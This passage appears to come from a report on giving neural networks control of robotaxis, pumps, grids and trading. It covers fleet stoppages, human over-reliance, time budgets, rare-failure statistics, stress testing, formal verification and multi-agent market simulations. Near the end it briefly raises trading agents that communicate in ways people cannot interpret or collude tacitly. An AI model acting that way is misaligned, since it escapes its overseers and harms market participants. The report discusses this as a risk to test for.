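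A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days assumes that cars run into difficulty independently of one another. In a power cut, they all meet dark junctions at the same time, and their requests for help queue up. This would also happen if the cars ran on written rules, but a neural network makes the queue harder to plan for, because nobody can read from its weights how often it will request help in conditions it has not encountered.

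Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each request from a car took one minute, they could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. Their actual spare capacity is unknown, because Waymo has not published how long requests take or how often cars make them. US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies, and all of them refused to disclose how often their cars make requests, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

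Adding helpers does not guarantee correct answers either. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) described an incident near Austin schools in which a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and its software sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. The companies had assured the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice. In this case it did not, which is unsurprising if the software sent the query because it could not determine whether the signals were on.

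### Driverless fleets that stopped in 2026

The largest stoppage reported in China came on 31 March 2026, when taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service halted on main roads in Wuhan. The news site 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put the number at 80 to 100, while the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives at least 100. 凤凰网 also reported several collisions in which drivers behind could not avoid the stationary cars. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Police said nobody was injured, according to the AI Incident Database.

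凤凰网 attributed the Wuhan stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. If so, the failure differed from the one in San Francisco, where the cars could still reach the remote staff but the staff could not keep up. Baidu had still not published the cause more than five months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The police had announced only a preliminary finding of a "system failure". Baidu's engineers may well know the cause, but regulators elsewhere and competing firms cannot learn from it unless Baidu shares it.

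San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China resumed new authorisations for driverless taxis in July, after suspending them for several months. Apollo Go returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August. A draft national standard would require a car to use its own systems to cope with losing its connection or remote help. This requirement directly addresses the danger of cars stopping by default, which is safe in a car park but much less safe on a ring road.

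Later stoppages in San Francisco had different causes. On 4 July, some of Waymo's electric cars ran out of charge in a holiday traffic jam and then blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that on 18 November several taxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and that Waymo suspended the service. Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived, according to *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026).

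In each case, one condition affected many cars at once, and the stopped cars made traffic worse for the rest. A dead battery is not evidence of a neural network failure, since any electric taxi can run out of charge in a jam. Waymo paused its service before the storm, so it did not have to rely on its cars to detect conditions they could not handle. This precaution only works for dangers that somebody can forecast.

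### One model in every car

Cars that share a trained model can make the same mistake in the same place. If 1,000 human drivers pass an unfamiliar type of road barrier, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it, on average one driver will misread it, and the chance that more than five will is about 0.06%. If 1,000 cars share a model that misreads one in every 1,000 new types of barrier, the average is still one mistake per type, but all the mistakes happen at a single type, which every car misreads. In practice the angle and the light would vary, so some cars would pass that barrier safely. Even so, a fleet can have a better average record than human drivers and still have a greater risk of many simultaneous failures.

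California restricted Waymo in November 2026 after an incident of this kind. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three of the company's cars had entered the same closed construction zone on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt. The incident does not prove that a shared model was responsible, because three human drivers might also follow one another past a badly marked closure. Waymo nevertheless treated the problem as one that might affect its whole fleet. The order covered only California, but the company took its cars off freeways in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

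The main reply to this worry is that a shared model also lets a company correct a fault in every vehicle at once. No company could retrain thousands of human drivers in a day, since each would have to learn the lesson separately, and some never would. When Waymo found that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on, it updated the software on 17 November 2025. Waymo believed the updated cars handled such buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB recorded that the formal recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

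The argument is sound if the company has found the right fault. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after an earlier update, and others followed in January. On 25 March 2026, months after the recall, another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370. At least one of the later incidents involved the remote employee's mistake, which an update to the driving software would not necessarily have prevented. The California freeway order likewise cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrections.

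These cases suggest that distributing a correction is much easier than confirming that it works. Waymo has described the school bus fault only as a software issue, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company retrained a network or corrected a written rule. If it retrained a network on more pictures of school buses, its engineers could not list the buses the network would still misjudge. A central update can also introduce a new fault into every car at once.

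### Rail and air, where learned models mostly advise

Railways rely on conventional logic to keep trains apart. An interlocking, the system that sets signals and points, blocks any combination that would put two trains on a collision course. Driverless metros have operated since the 1980s with programmed controls, usually on tracks closed to road traffic and pedestrians, so the controls don't need to recognise either. Railways mostly use learned models outside these controls, to find defects in pictures of the track, predict which parts will break, and forecast delays. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, has used software that recommends to dispatchers how to reorder trains after a disruption.

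These railway uses leave plenty of time for decisions, and a person or an interlocking checks the model's output before it affects a train. A bad recommendation may spread a delay, but the interlocking will still block a conflicting route. A model that misses a cracked rail is more dangerous if the railway has cut its other inspections because it trusts the model. Driverless trains on ordinary lines would need to detect people and vehicles on the track, so they would face the same perception problems as driverless cars while taking far longer to stop.

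In aviation, too, learned models mainly forecast and advise. Air traffic organisations use them to predict routes and arrival times, and airlines use them to plan maintenance. The rules for certifying aircraft software are one reason they are not used for more. Engineers must normally trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, but a network's weights do not correspond to individual requirements. Researchers have trained networks to replace the large tables of advice in a collision-avoidance system and have proved some properties of those networks, but these proofs do not provide the tracing that the rules normally require.

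The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts learned systems by how much authority they have. Its guidance of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and that people can still override. It leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers must define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training data represent those conditions. EASA also expects them to freeze the model before approval, so it cannot keep learning in flight.

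In its July 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which changes while it operates. It proposed starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. Freezing a model makes its failures easier to reproduce, but it does not prevent distribution shift. It also does not prevent correlated errors, because every aircraft with the approved version has the same weights. Two identical British flight-planning computers failed in a similar way in 2023, when both stopped on the same flight plan.

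The need for approval also makes it slower to correct a fleet of aircraft than a fleet of taxis. A safety-critical change to aircraft software needs evidence that it has not created a new fault, and until then the operator may have to switch the function off or ground the aircraft. The delay is easier to tolerate when the model is only advisory, because the crew can fly without it.

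## Deciding whether to connect a network and how much authority to give it

A team that wants to connect a neural network to a market, a pump or a fleet has five things to settle, and each answer limits the next:

1. State the task, including the worst that a wrong output could do.
2. Ask whether a model that people can read does the task well enough.
3. Compute the time budget for each serious failure.
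4. Choose how much authority the network gets.
5. Write down who may withdraw that authority.

A team that starts with the fourth step can end up assigning a person to guard against a failure that is over before she notices it.

### Stating the task

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners including agencies from six other countries, advises operators to check first whether an established technology already meets the need. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes. In the document's worked example, a fictional company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company's targets, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, are specific enough to test.

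The example lists only the risk that the company replaces equipment too early. A generator that the model wrongly classifies as healthy could do far more damage, so a task statement should quantify the harm from both errors.

A water company might write that the network's task is to decide every 15 minutes whether to pump water up to the hilltop tank, using cheap electricity where possible, without letting the tank overflow or run dry. For that task, the network needs to control one pump but doesn't need access to the chlorine dosing.

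### Whether a readable model is good enough

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In her account, an explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, but if the two match only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which. Even a close imitation may rely on different inputs, so engineers who investigate a failure have two models to troubleshoot.

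Rudin also called it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data, such as a table of cables with their ages and past repairs. In her team's project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms they tried on a fixed data set performed within 1% of each other. The team gained more by reading the models and using what they learned to correct mistakes in the data. Their most accurate models were simple ones. This evidence comes from her own project, and its forecasts left people time to act.

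She describes one way to put a price on simplicity, which is to choose the model with the lowest value of

error + *λ* × size

where error is the share of cases the model gets wrong, size is its number of rules, and *λ* is the accuracy the team would give up to have one rule fewer. With *λ* = 0.01, a model with three rules and 12% error scores 0.15. One with eight rules and 9% error scores 0.17, so the team would choose the shorter one. Rudin concedes that finding the best such model can be computationally hard and that many organisations lack the skills to build one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, goes further and doubts that a high-stakes decision ever truly requires an opaque model.

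The usual reply is that readable models do lose accuracy on some tasks. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, accepts that complexity does not guarantee accuracy, but says it can help when the relationship being modelled is complicated and data are plentiful. The additive model, a common readable design, gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. In the toy trading network described earlier, a falling price could count for or against selling, depending on the surplus of sellers. An additive model can't learn that unless its designer adds a joint term for the two inputs. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose performance where interactions among many inputs dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones.

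In recent comparisons on tabular data, choosing a readable model over an opaque one lost anywhere from no accuracy to a great deal, depending on which readable models people tried. *XNNTab* (2025) compared both kinds of classifier on seven data sets using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The best readable model was at most 0.02 behind the best opaque one on six data sets and 0.064 behind on the seventh. When the only readable models considered were plain decision trees and logistic regression, the gap ranged from 0.015 to 0.19. The best readable model was usually the developers' own, a network redesigned so that people can describe its internal features, and developers tend to tune their own method most carefully. Among the opaque models, boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, were the most accurate on six data sets,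 and the ordinary neural network was the most accurate on one.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) gives better guidance on which readable model to try. The study compared 16 methods on 216 data sets but included no opaque model. Explainable boosting machines (additive models with a few joint terms) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were best at predicting quantities, and both stayed near the top when the test data differed from the training data. Explainable boosting machines were also best at sorting cases into classes, but the other methods had no stable ranking on that task, so a team has to try several. Some readable models are slow to build. One method that searches for the smallest good decision tree took about a hundred times as long as ordinary tree-building.

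A team can judge whether a gap in accuracy between a network and a readable model matters by counting the events it would affect. Suppose 100 cables fail in a year, and the network predicts 82 of the failures while the readable model predicts 80. By choosing the readable model, the company would accept two more surprise failures a year in exchange for a model its engineers can correct directly. For camera images, or for a power-flow network whose only advantage is speed, a readable model may not be a realistic alternative, and the network should be compared with the conventional method. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A company can adopt that rule itself without waiting for a law.

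### Computing the time budget

For a trading system, the calculation is a division:

time budget = (acceptable loss − cost of stopping) / loss per minute

If a faulty program loses $10 million a minute and the firm can bear a loss of $20 million, the firm has two minutes to stop it, assuming that stopping costs nothing. Knight Capital lost money at about this average rate for 45 minutes. A person who needs ten minutes to understand the fault cannot be the safeguard, because the firm would lose $100 million in that time. If selling off the unwanted positions would cost another $5 million, the firm has only 90 seconds, and if the first sign of trouble appears a minute after the losses begin, only 30 seconds remain to respond.

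The firm can slow the losses or shorten the time she needs to respond. If it caps the program's trading so that a fault costs at most $1 million a minute, losing $20 million would take at least 20 minutes, which is enough time for her to notice the fault, understand it and act. The firm can also let her stop the program before she understands what went wrong. If she takes 30 seconds to see the loss and another 30 to press the button, the firm loses $10 million without the cap, plus the cost of selling the positions. But this works only if her screen shows the loss and she doesn't have to justify the decision first.

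Some of a machine's errors leave less time to correct them than others. Suppose the hilltop tank holds 5,800 cubic metres of water and has room for 200 more, the pump delivers 900 an hour and the town uses 500. If the network wrongly leaves the pump on, the tank overflows in half an hour, but if it wrongly leaves the pump off, the water lasts more than 11 hours. An engineer who lives an hour away can get there in time to keep the tank from running empty, but preventing the overflow requires an automatic safeguard.

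A person also needs more time when several systems fail together. If one engineer looks after ten such tanks and each takes her five minutes, she reaches the last one after 45 minutes. A company should therefore calculate the time budget both for a single fault and for its worst shared failure, such as a bad update that reaches every site.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong | How that shows |
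|---|---|---|---|
| Network finds patterns, simple model acts | People can read and correct whatever acts | The pattern was a coincidence or no longer holds | One identifiable rule starts to perform badly |
| Network advises a person | She may know things that are missing from the data | She accepts advice out of habit | Staff almost never reject advice, even when it is wrong |
| Network acts within bounds | It is fast, and each action has a known maximum | Many permitted actions add up to harm | Outputs stay at the limit, or the running total climbs |
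| Network acts directly | It can respond when a person would be too slow | Harm outruns the staff | The first sign may be the harm itself |

In the first arrangement, engineers use the network once, at the design stage, and never connect it to the pump. They might use it to find that demand rises on warm evenings when schools are closed, then add that as a rule. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version of this, in which a large pre-trained model helps to choose the joint terms for an additive model. Trading firms that use deep learning to find signals and then trade through more predictable programs do something similar. However, the simple model can't use any pattern too complicated to write down. For most tasks with structured data, it makes sense to consider the other arrangements only if this one won't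 work.

Having the network only advise operators suits decisions that allow plenty of time and involve facts the network cannot see, such as a burst main that an engineer has just heard about by telephone. The weakness of this arrangement is how people treat the advice.

Limits have to cover totals over time as well as individual actions, and a program outside the network has to enforce them. A network that may change a battery site's output by 5 MW each minute can move it by 300 MW in an hour without breaking the per-minute limit. Knight's router did its damage through more than 4 million separate trades. Operators should investigate a network that repeatedly reaches its limit, even if nothing has gone wrong yet, because only the limit is stopping it from going further.

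Giving a network direct authority is easiest to defend where its mistakes are small and reversible. A driverless car is a harder case because its software must brake within fractions of a second, too quickly for a remote employee to approve each decision. CISA and its partners urge caution with any system that directly influences physical control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

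### What happens to the people who supervise

Experiments in medicine give the clearest measurements of over-reliance. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. A power company that relies on an expert to catch a network's errors should expect the expert to miss many of them, although the rate could be higher or lower in a control room than in a radiology reading room.

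Operators can also lose skill when the network works well. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

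Automation puts thinking skills more at risk than manual ones. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. An operator would need those thinking skills to notice that a network had gone wrong.

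CIGRÉ, the international association of power-system engineers, warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI and recommend training staff to check its outputs by other means, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. A supervisor can test whether staff catch errors by occasionally inserting wrong advice in a drill and counting how often they reject it.

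### Whether a person must approve every action

The agencies' December 2025 guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of physical equipment when no person takes part in the decision. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Its examples for controllers, pumps and plants are mostly predictive models that spot anomalies or recommend maintenance, while language models are used in the business offices. It also asks operators to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to a system without AI. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't forbid active control, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for industrial plants.

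In a 2024 paper on AI in real-time grid operations, the grid reliability body NERC similarly argued that operators should make the final decisions. Utilities appear to agree for now, but Utility Dive reported a continuing concern that algorithms could bypass human decisions and cause the failures they were meant to prevent.

Breeden took a different view for finance in June 2026, saying that the Bank of England's rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that expecting a person to approve everything they do is "unlikely to be realistic." She suggested more sophisticated governance, and possibly market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026) called this a potential shift, after years in which the Bank had insisted existing frameworks were sufficient. Breeden was mostly describing what may happen, since she also said trading firms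 so far use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

She is right on the narrow point. A person approving one of Knight's 4 million trades every second, without rest, would have needed 46 days to review 45 minutes of trading. Approval at that pace would be a formality, and the mammogram experiment suggests it would catch little. Even on the grid, "the final say" cannot mean approving each action, because protective relays and automatic generation control already act without human approval.

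The positions are closer than they look, because they concern different numbers of decisions and different amounts of time to make them. Operators in a control room that receives six recommendations an hour can consider each one. Managers of a payments system can't review every payment, but they can decide in advance what an agent may spend and which payments must wait for a person. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a follow-up that the Australian Signals Directorate published with allied agencies in May 2026, moves in this direction by reserving human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. For moderate stakes, the agencies suggest that several agents approve an action together, which is weak protection if all of them run on the same model and share its mistakes.

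The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* describes a middle position called human-on-the-loop, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene when necessary. This saves labour, but it is safe only if the time budget is longer than the time those people need to intervene. Official advice is not fully settled. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still recommended keeping a person in the loop to review, approve and monitor what agents do. The same advice told individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks.

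An operator can resolve most cases by asking whether staff can reverse the action and whether they can judge it before it does serious harm. If they have time to judge it but could not reverse it, a person should approve it. If they can reverse it but have no time to judge it first, the network can act within bounds while people review samples afterwards. If they can do neither, human approval offers no real protection, and the operator should use a conventional control or find a way to slow the process down. Breeden's argument shows that human approval doesn't scale, but that is no reason to hand an irreversible action to the network merely because the action is fast.

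### Writing down who may withdraw authority

A written rule for withdrawing the network's authority should name a role that is staffed on every shift and a measurable trigger. For the hilltop tank, the rule might be, "The duty operator switches the network off if the tank is above 95% with the pump running, or whenever she doubts a reading." She shouldn't need a diagnosis or a manager's permission. Knight's technicians had no clear rule like this when their router failed.

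The rule also has to bind the supplier. CISA and its partners advise operators to specify in contracts when AI features can be disabled, and to keep control over disabling them. *Agentic AI addendum statements whole AI lifecycle*, from the same Australian government standard, requires agencies to document who is accountable for autonomous decisions and how staff escalate problems.

Restoring a network's authority should be harder than withdrawing it. One operator may switch the network off on a suspicion, but that operator and a second person should see evidence that the fault is gone before they switch it back on. Operators should also require evidence before giving a newly connected network authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an AI agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures. A water company might use the network only for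 advice for three months, then let it run the pump while the tank is between 40% and 80% full, and return to advice only if the level leaves that range twice in a month.

All this assumes that somebody can still run the pumps without the network. The duty operators could run them by hand for one shift a month, which would keep them in practice and show how many people the job takes. If the company cannot staff manual operation at night, it needs another fallback before it gives the network authority during those hours.

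## Testing a network before it is connected

The company with the hilltop tank has decided what its network would control and who could switch it off, but it still has to find out whether the network does the job safely. It can replay past data, simulate stress, add other learning systems, connect real equipment, and finally run the network on live inputs while somebody else stays in control. The early tests allow millions of trials under simplified conditions, while the last uses real conditions but may yield only a hundred trials a day. The company should decide when each test will end before it sees any results, because a team that decides afterwards tends to stop when the results look good.

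### Past data

Developers usually train the network on one period and measure its errors on a later one. They need a later period because a network tested on minutes held back at random will have trained on the minutes just before and after each one, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will perform next month.

Replaying recorded data through a network is inexpensive and finds obvious faults, such as a demand forecast that goes wrong every bank holiday. Its main weakness is that the recorded data does not change in response to the network's actions. If a trading network sells 75,000 contracts in a replay of an ordinary afternoon, the program fills every order at the recorded prices, even though a sale of that size helped set off the flash crash of 2010.

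Testing many versions on the same past data also makes the results less reliable. If a firm tries 100 worthless trading strategies, each with an even chance of making money in any year, about three will make a profit in every year of a five-year replay. The firm therefore needs a final period that nobody has used to choose between versions, and it can use that period only once. If the network beats the present method in that period, further replays add little evidence.

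Language models are also hard to test on past data, because a model trained on text from 2025 has been trained on accounts of what happened in 2023. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed in 2025 that such models could recall exact economic figures from before the end of their training data. A language model trading in a replay of past markets can therefore seem to predict events that it is recalling, so a fair test requires data from after its training data ends.

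### How many trials a rare failure takes

A network that has passed every trial may still fail too often. If it fails with probability *q* in each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large *q* could be before an unbroken run of passes would be surprising, and they usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

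If a network completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that. To show a rate below one in a million, a team needs about three million relevant trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the team needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

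Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

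In practice, trials are rarely independent. A trading network that makes 10,000 decisions a day makes three million in 300 trading days. But if it fails only on a certain kind of day, such as one when a large fund collapses, the firm has only 300 trials. The bound on the failure rate is then 1% of days, or two or three trading days a year.

Distribution shift can do more damage. Suppose all three million trials came from ordinary conditions, but one live decision in a hundred is made in conditions the tests left out. If the network fails in 1% of those decisions, its overall failure rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the supposed bound. The formula doesn't account for this, because the missing conditions contributed no trials. The count also applies to only one set of weights, so a firm that retrains its network every month can't simply add the old trials to the new ones.

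### Simulated stress and the search for the worst case

Real crises are too rare to test a network on, so developers simulate them. They freeze a simulated sensor, remove a power line or drop a price by 10% in a minute, and record what the network does. These tests cover conditions that are missing from past data. But developers can only test scenarios they think of, and a network can pass two scenarios and still fail in conditions between them. Hall argued that firms should therefore use adversarial techniques to create stress scenarios, because they cannot rely on networks to respond smoothly as conditions change.

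An adversarial search looks for the worst case instead of sampling typical ones. The tester chooses a measure of harm, such as how much a tank overflows. A program runs a simulated case, changes the inputs slightly, keeps any change that increases the harm, and repeats this from many starting points. If the tester has the network's weights, the program can also calculate which small change would increase the harm most.

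A search guided by the results of earlier trials can find a failure in far fewer trials than random sampling. Suppose a failure occurs only when each of ten unrelated inputs is in the top tenth of its range. Random sampling would hit that combination about once in ten billion trials. If the harm grows whenever any one input moves closer to its top tenth, a search can adjust the inputs one at a time and find the failure in about 100 trials.

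An unrestricted search for failures may return cases that could never happen, such as a town using no water at noon in a heatwave. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues addressed this problem in 2015, when they tested a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system in simulation. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searched for the most likely sequence of events that ended in a near-collision, so that engineers could address the most likely dangers first.

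A search that finds nothing does not prove that the network is safe, because the program may not have tried every harmful case. Testers can check the search itself by planting a fault and seeing whether the program finds it. If it does, they can reasonably stop once the search has used the computing time set in advance. If the search finds a plausible harmful case, testers should return the network to its developers, even if nobody can tell how often that case would occur.

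### Proving what a network cannot do

Formal verification can rule out the worse case that a search might miss. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that every input in a stated range gives an acceptable output. The toy trading network described earlier is small enough to verify by hand. It sells when its score is above 0.5, and it computes that score from the surplus of sell orders, *s*, and the price fall in per cent, *p*:

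A = max(0, 2*s* + *p* − 0.4)
B = max(0, 4*p* − *s*)
score = 1.5A − 2B

Suppose the firm wants proof that the network never sells while *s* is between 0 and 0.3 and *p* is between 0 and 0.2. The simplest method, interval bounds, passes whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The sum inside A ranges from −0.4, when both inputs are 0, to 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4, when both are at their maximum. Negative sums become zero, so A lies between 0 and 0.4. The sum inside B ranges from −0.3 to 0.8, so B lies between 0 and 0.8. The highest score these ranges allow uses the largest A and the smallest B, giving 1.5 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.6. This is above 0.5, so the proof fails.

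The network may still be safe. A reaches 0.4 only when *p* is 0.2, while B can be zero only when *p* is 0.075 or less, so no single input produces both. The verifier can allow for this by splitting the range of *p* and checking each half:

| Range of *p* | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 | −1.6 to 0.6 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.8 to 0.45 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.8 | −1.6 to 0.4 |

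The score stays below 0.5 in both halves, so the network never sells in the range. If the firm extended the range of *s* to 0.5, no amount of splitting would prove that the network never sells, because *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.2 produce a score of 0.6. A complete verifier would return such an input as a counterexample.

The computation needed for an exact proof, like those for the power-flow networks described earlier, grows quickly with the size of the network because each hidden unit can be on or off. Two units have four combinations, and 300 have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can rule out most of these in large groups, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as networks grow. Interval bounds avoid checking combinations and take little more computation than running the network, but they tend to become looser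 with each layer.

### Proofs about aircraft and power grids

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks designed to replace a table of collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. The table took up over 2 gigabytes, and the networks less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 hidden units and output one of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn. For most of the networks, the verifier proved that they would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. It also found inputs for which networks violated some other requirements, and some searches ran out of time.

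Verifiers have improved greatly since then. A tool called α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025. The leading tools now settle nearly all the standard questions about the aircraft networks within two minutes each. They can also handle image networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove only that tiny changes to one picture don't change its label. Nothing comparable exists for large language models, partly because of their size and partly because nobody can write "gives dangerous advice" as a formula.

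A flight may be unsafe even if each of the network's decisions has been proven correct on its own. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the complete loop, in which the network's advice turns the aircraft, which changes the network's next input. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that only flew straight, they found encounters in which aircraft following an early version of the networks collided.

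Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis verified neural networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. On simulated grids of up to 162 buses, their method could prove that a network's answer stayed the same throughout a region of inputs, or find a small change to the input that wrongly reversed it. By 2025, Giraud and colleagues had proved limits for power-flow networks on grids of up to 793 buses, though some of the limits were very loose. Proofs about how a network's output affects a grid depend on the grid's layout. If the operator takes a line out of service, the same generator settings produce different flows, and the old proof no longer applies.

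Rounding can undermine a proof even for inputs within its stated range. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker could exploit the difference between the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume and the rounded arithmetic that computers use. Engineers can allow for this with a safety margin. For a small network with a few inputs and a clear limit, such as never running the pump when the tank is nearly full, a proof is still much stronger evidence than millions of successful tests.

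### A network among other networks

A proof about one network does not show how the market it joins will behave. Suppose a trading network's sales after each 1% fall push the price down by another 0.1%. In a replay of past data, a 2% shock stays at 2%. If the other nine firms in the market wait, the formula for correlated selling gives a total fall of 2.2%, which few testers would find alarming. If nine of the ten firms use the same network and the tenth waits, the fall is 20%. European rules already require firms to test their trading algorithms before use, but a firm that tests its network in isolation will miss this effect.

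Testers look for such effects by building a sandbox, a simulated market or service in which several agents act and learn together. Hall gives two further reasons to do this. Agents that learn together may start to communicate in ways people can't interpret. They may also influence one another's learning, which researchers call opponent shaping, so a network that behaved well at first can later respond differently to the same event.

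Hall also wanted stress tests to map a network's reaction function, meaning how its trading changes as the market changes, and to search for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks, like the one he imagined in Flo. These tests would go beyond checking whether a firm would survive its losses. A tester could lower the simulated price by 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% and record how much the network buys or sells each time. A network that buys after the first three falls and sells everything after the fourth would look stabilising in most tests. Hall wanted firms to keep repeating such tests because a network can forget earlier training and learn from its rivals.

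A simplified model cannot adequately replace the network in these tests because, as Hall points out, several subtly different networks can fit the same simplified description. If a trading network departs from its description and causes harm, he holds the manager responsible for the difference.

The choice of other agents in a test strongly affects the result. In the same simulated fund, Anand and colleagues found runs among Q-learners and unpredictable splits among language models. Testers also cannot assume that language models will behave like people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes an experiment based on a market in which human traders often create bubbles. Language models mostly kept the price near the asset's known value, and the researchers advised against using simulated markets of language models to imitate human ones. Ouyang and Sui's agents did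 reproduce several human patterns, so the resemblance probably depends on the model and the market.

A firm should test its network alongside copies of it, simple rule-based programs and several kinds of learning system. Each run has to last long enough for slow effects such as tacit collusion to appear. The firm can stop when new mixtures of these systems no longer change the outcome, though it still won't know which systems its competitors will connect later.

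### The Bank of England's simulations of herding

A central bank is better placed than any single firm to study a whole market. The Bank of England gained some experience of this through its system-wide exploratory scenario of 2023 and 2024. About 50 firms described how they would respond to a shock, then reconsidered after learning how others' actions had affected the market. Breeden said in June 2026 that AI made such work more important and should change how the Bank does it.

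The Bank had told Parliament about its AI simulations three months earlier. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank was working with foreign counterparts to learn what conditions might lead AI trading agents to herd and worsen a period of stress, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reported that the Bank was also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

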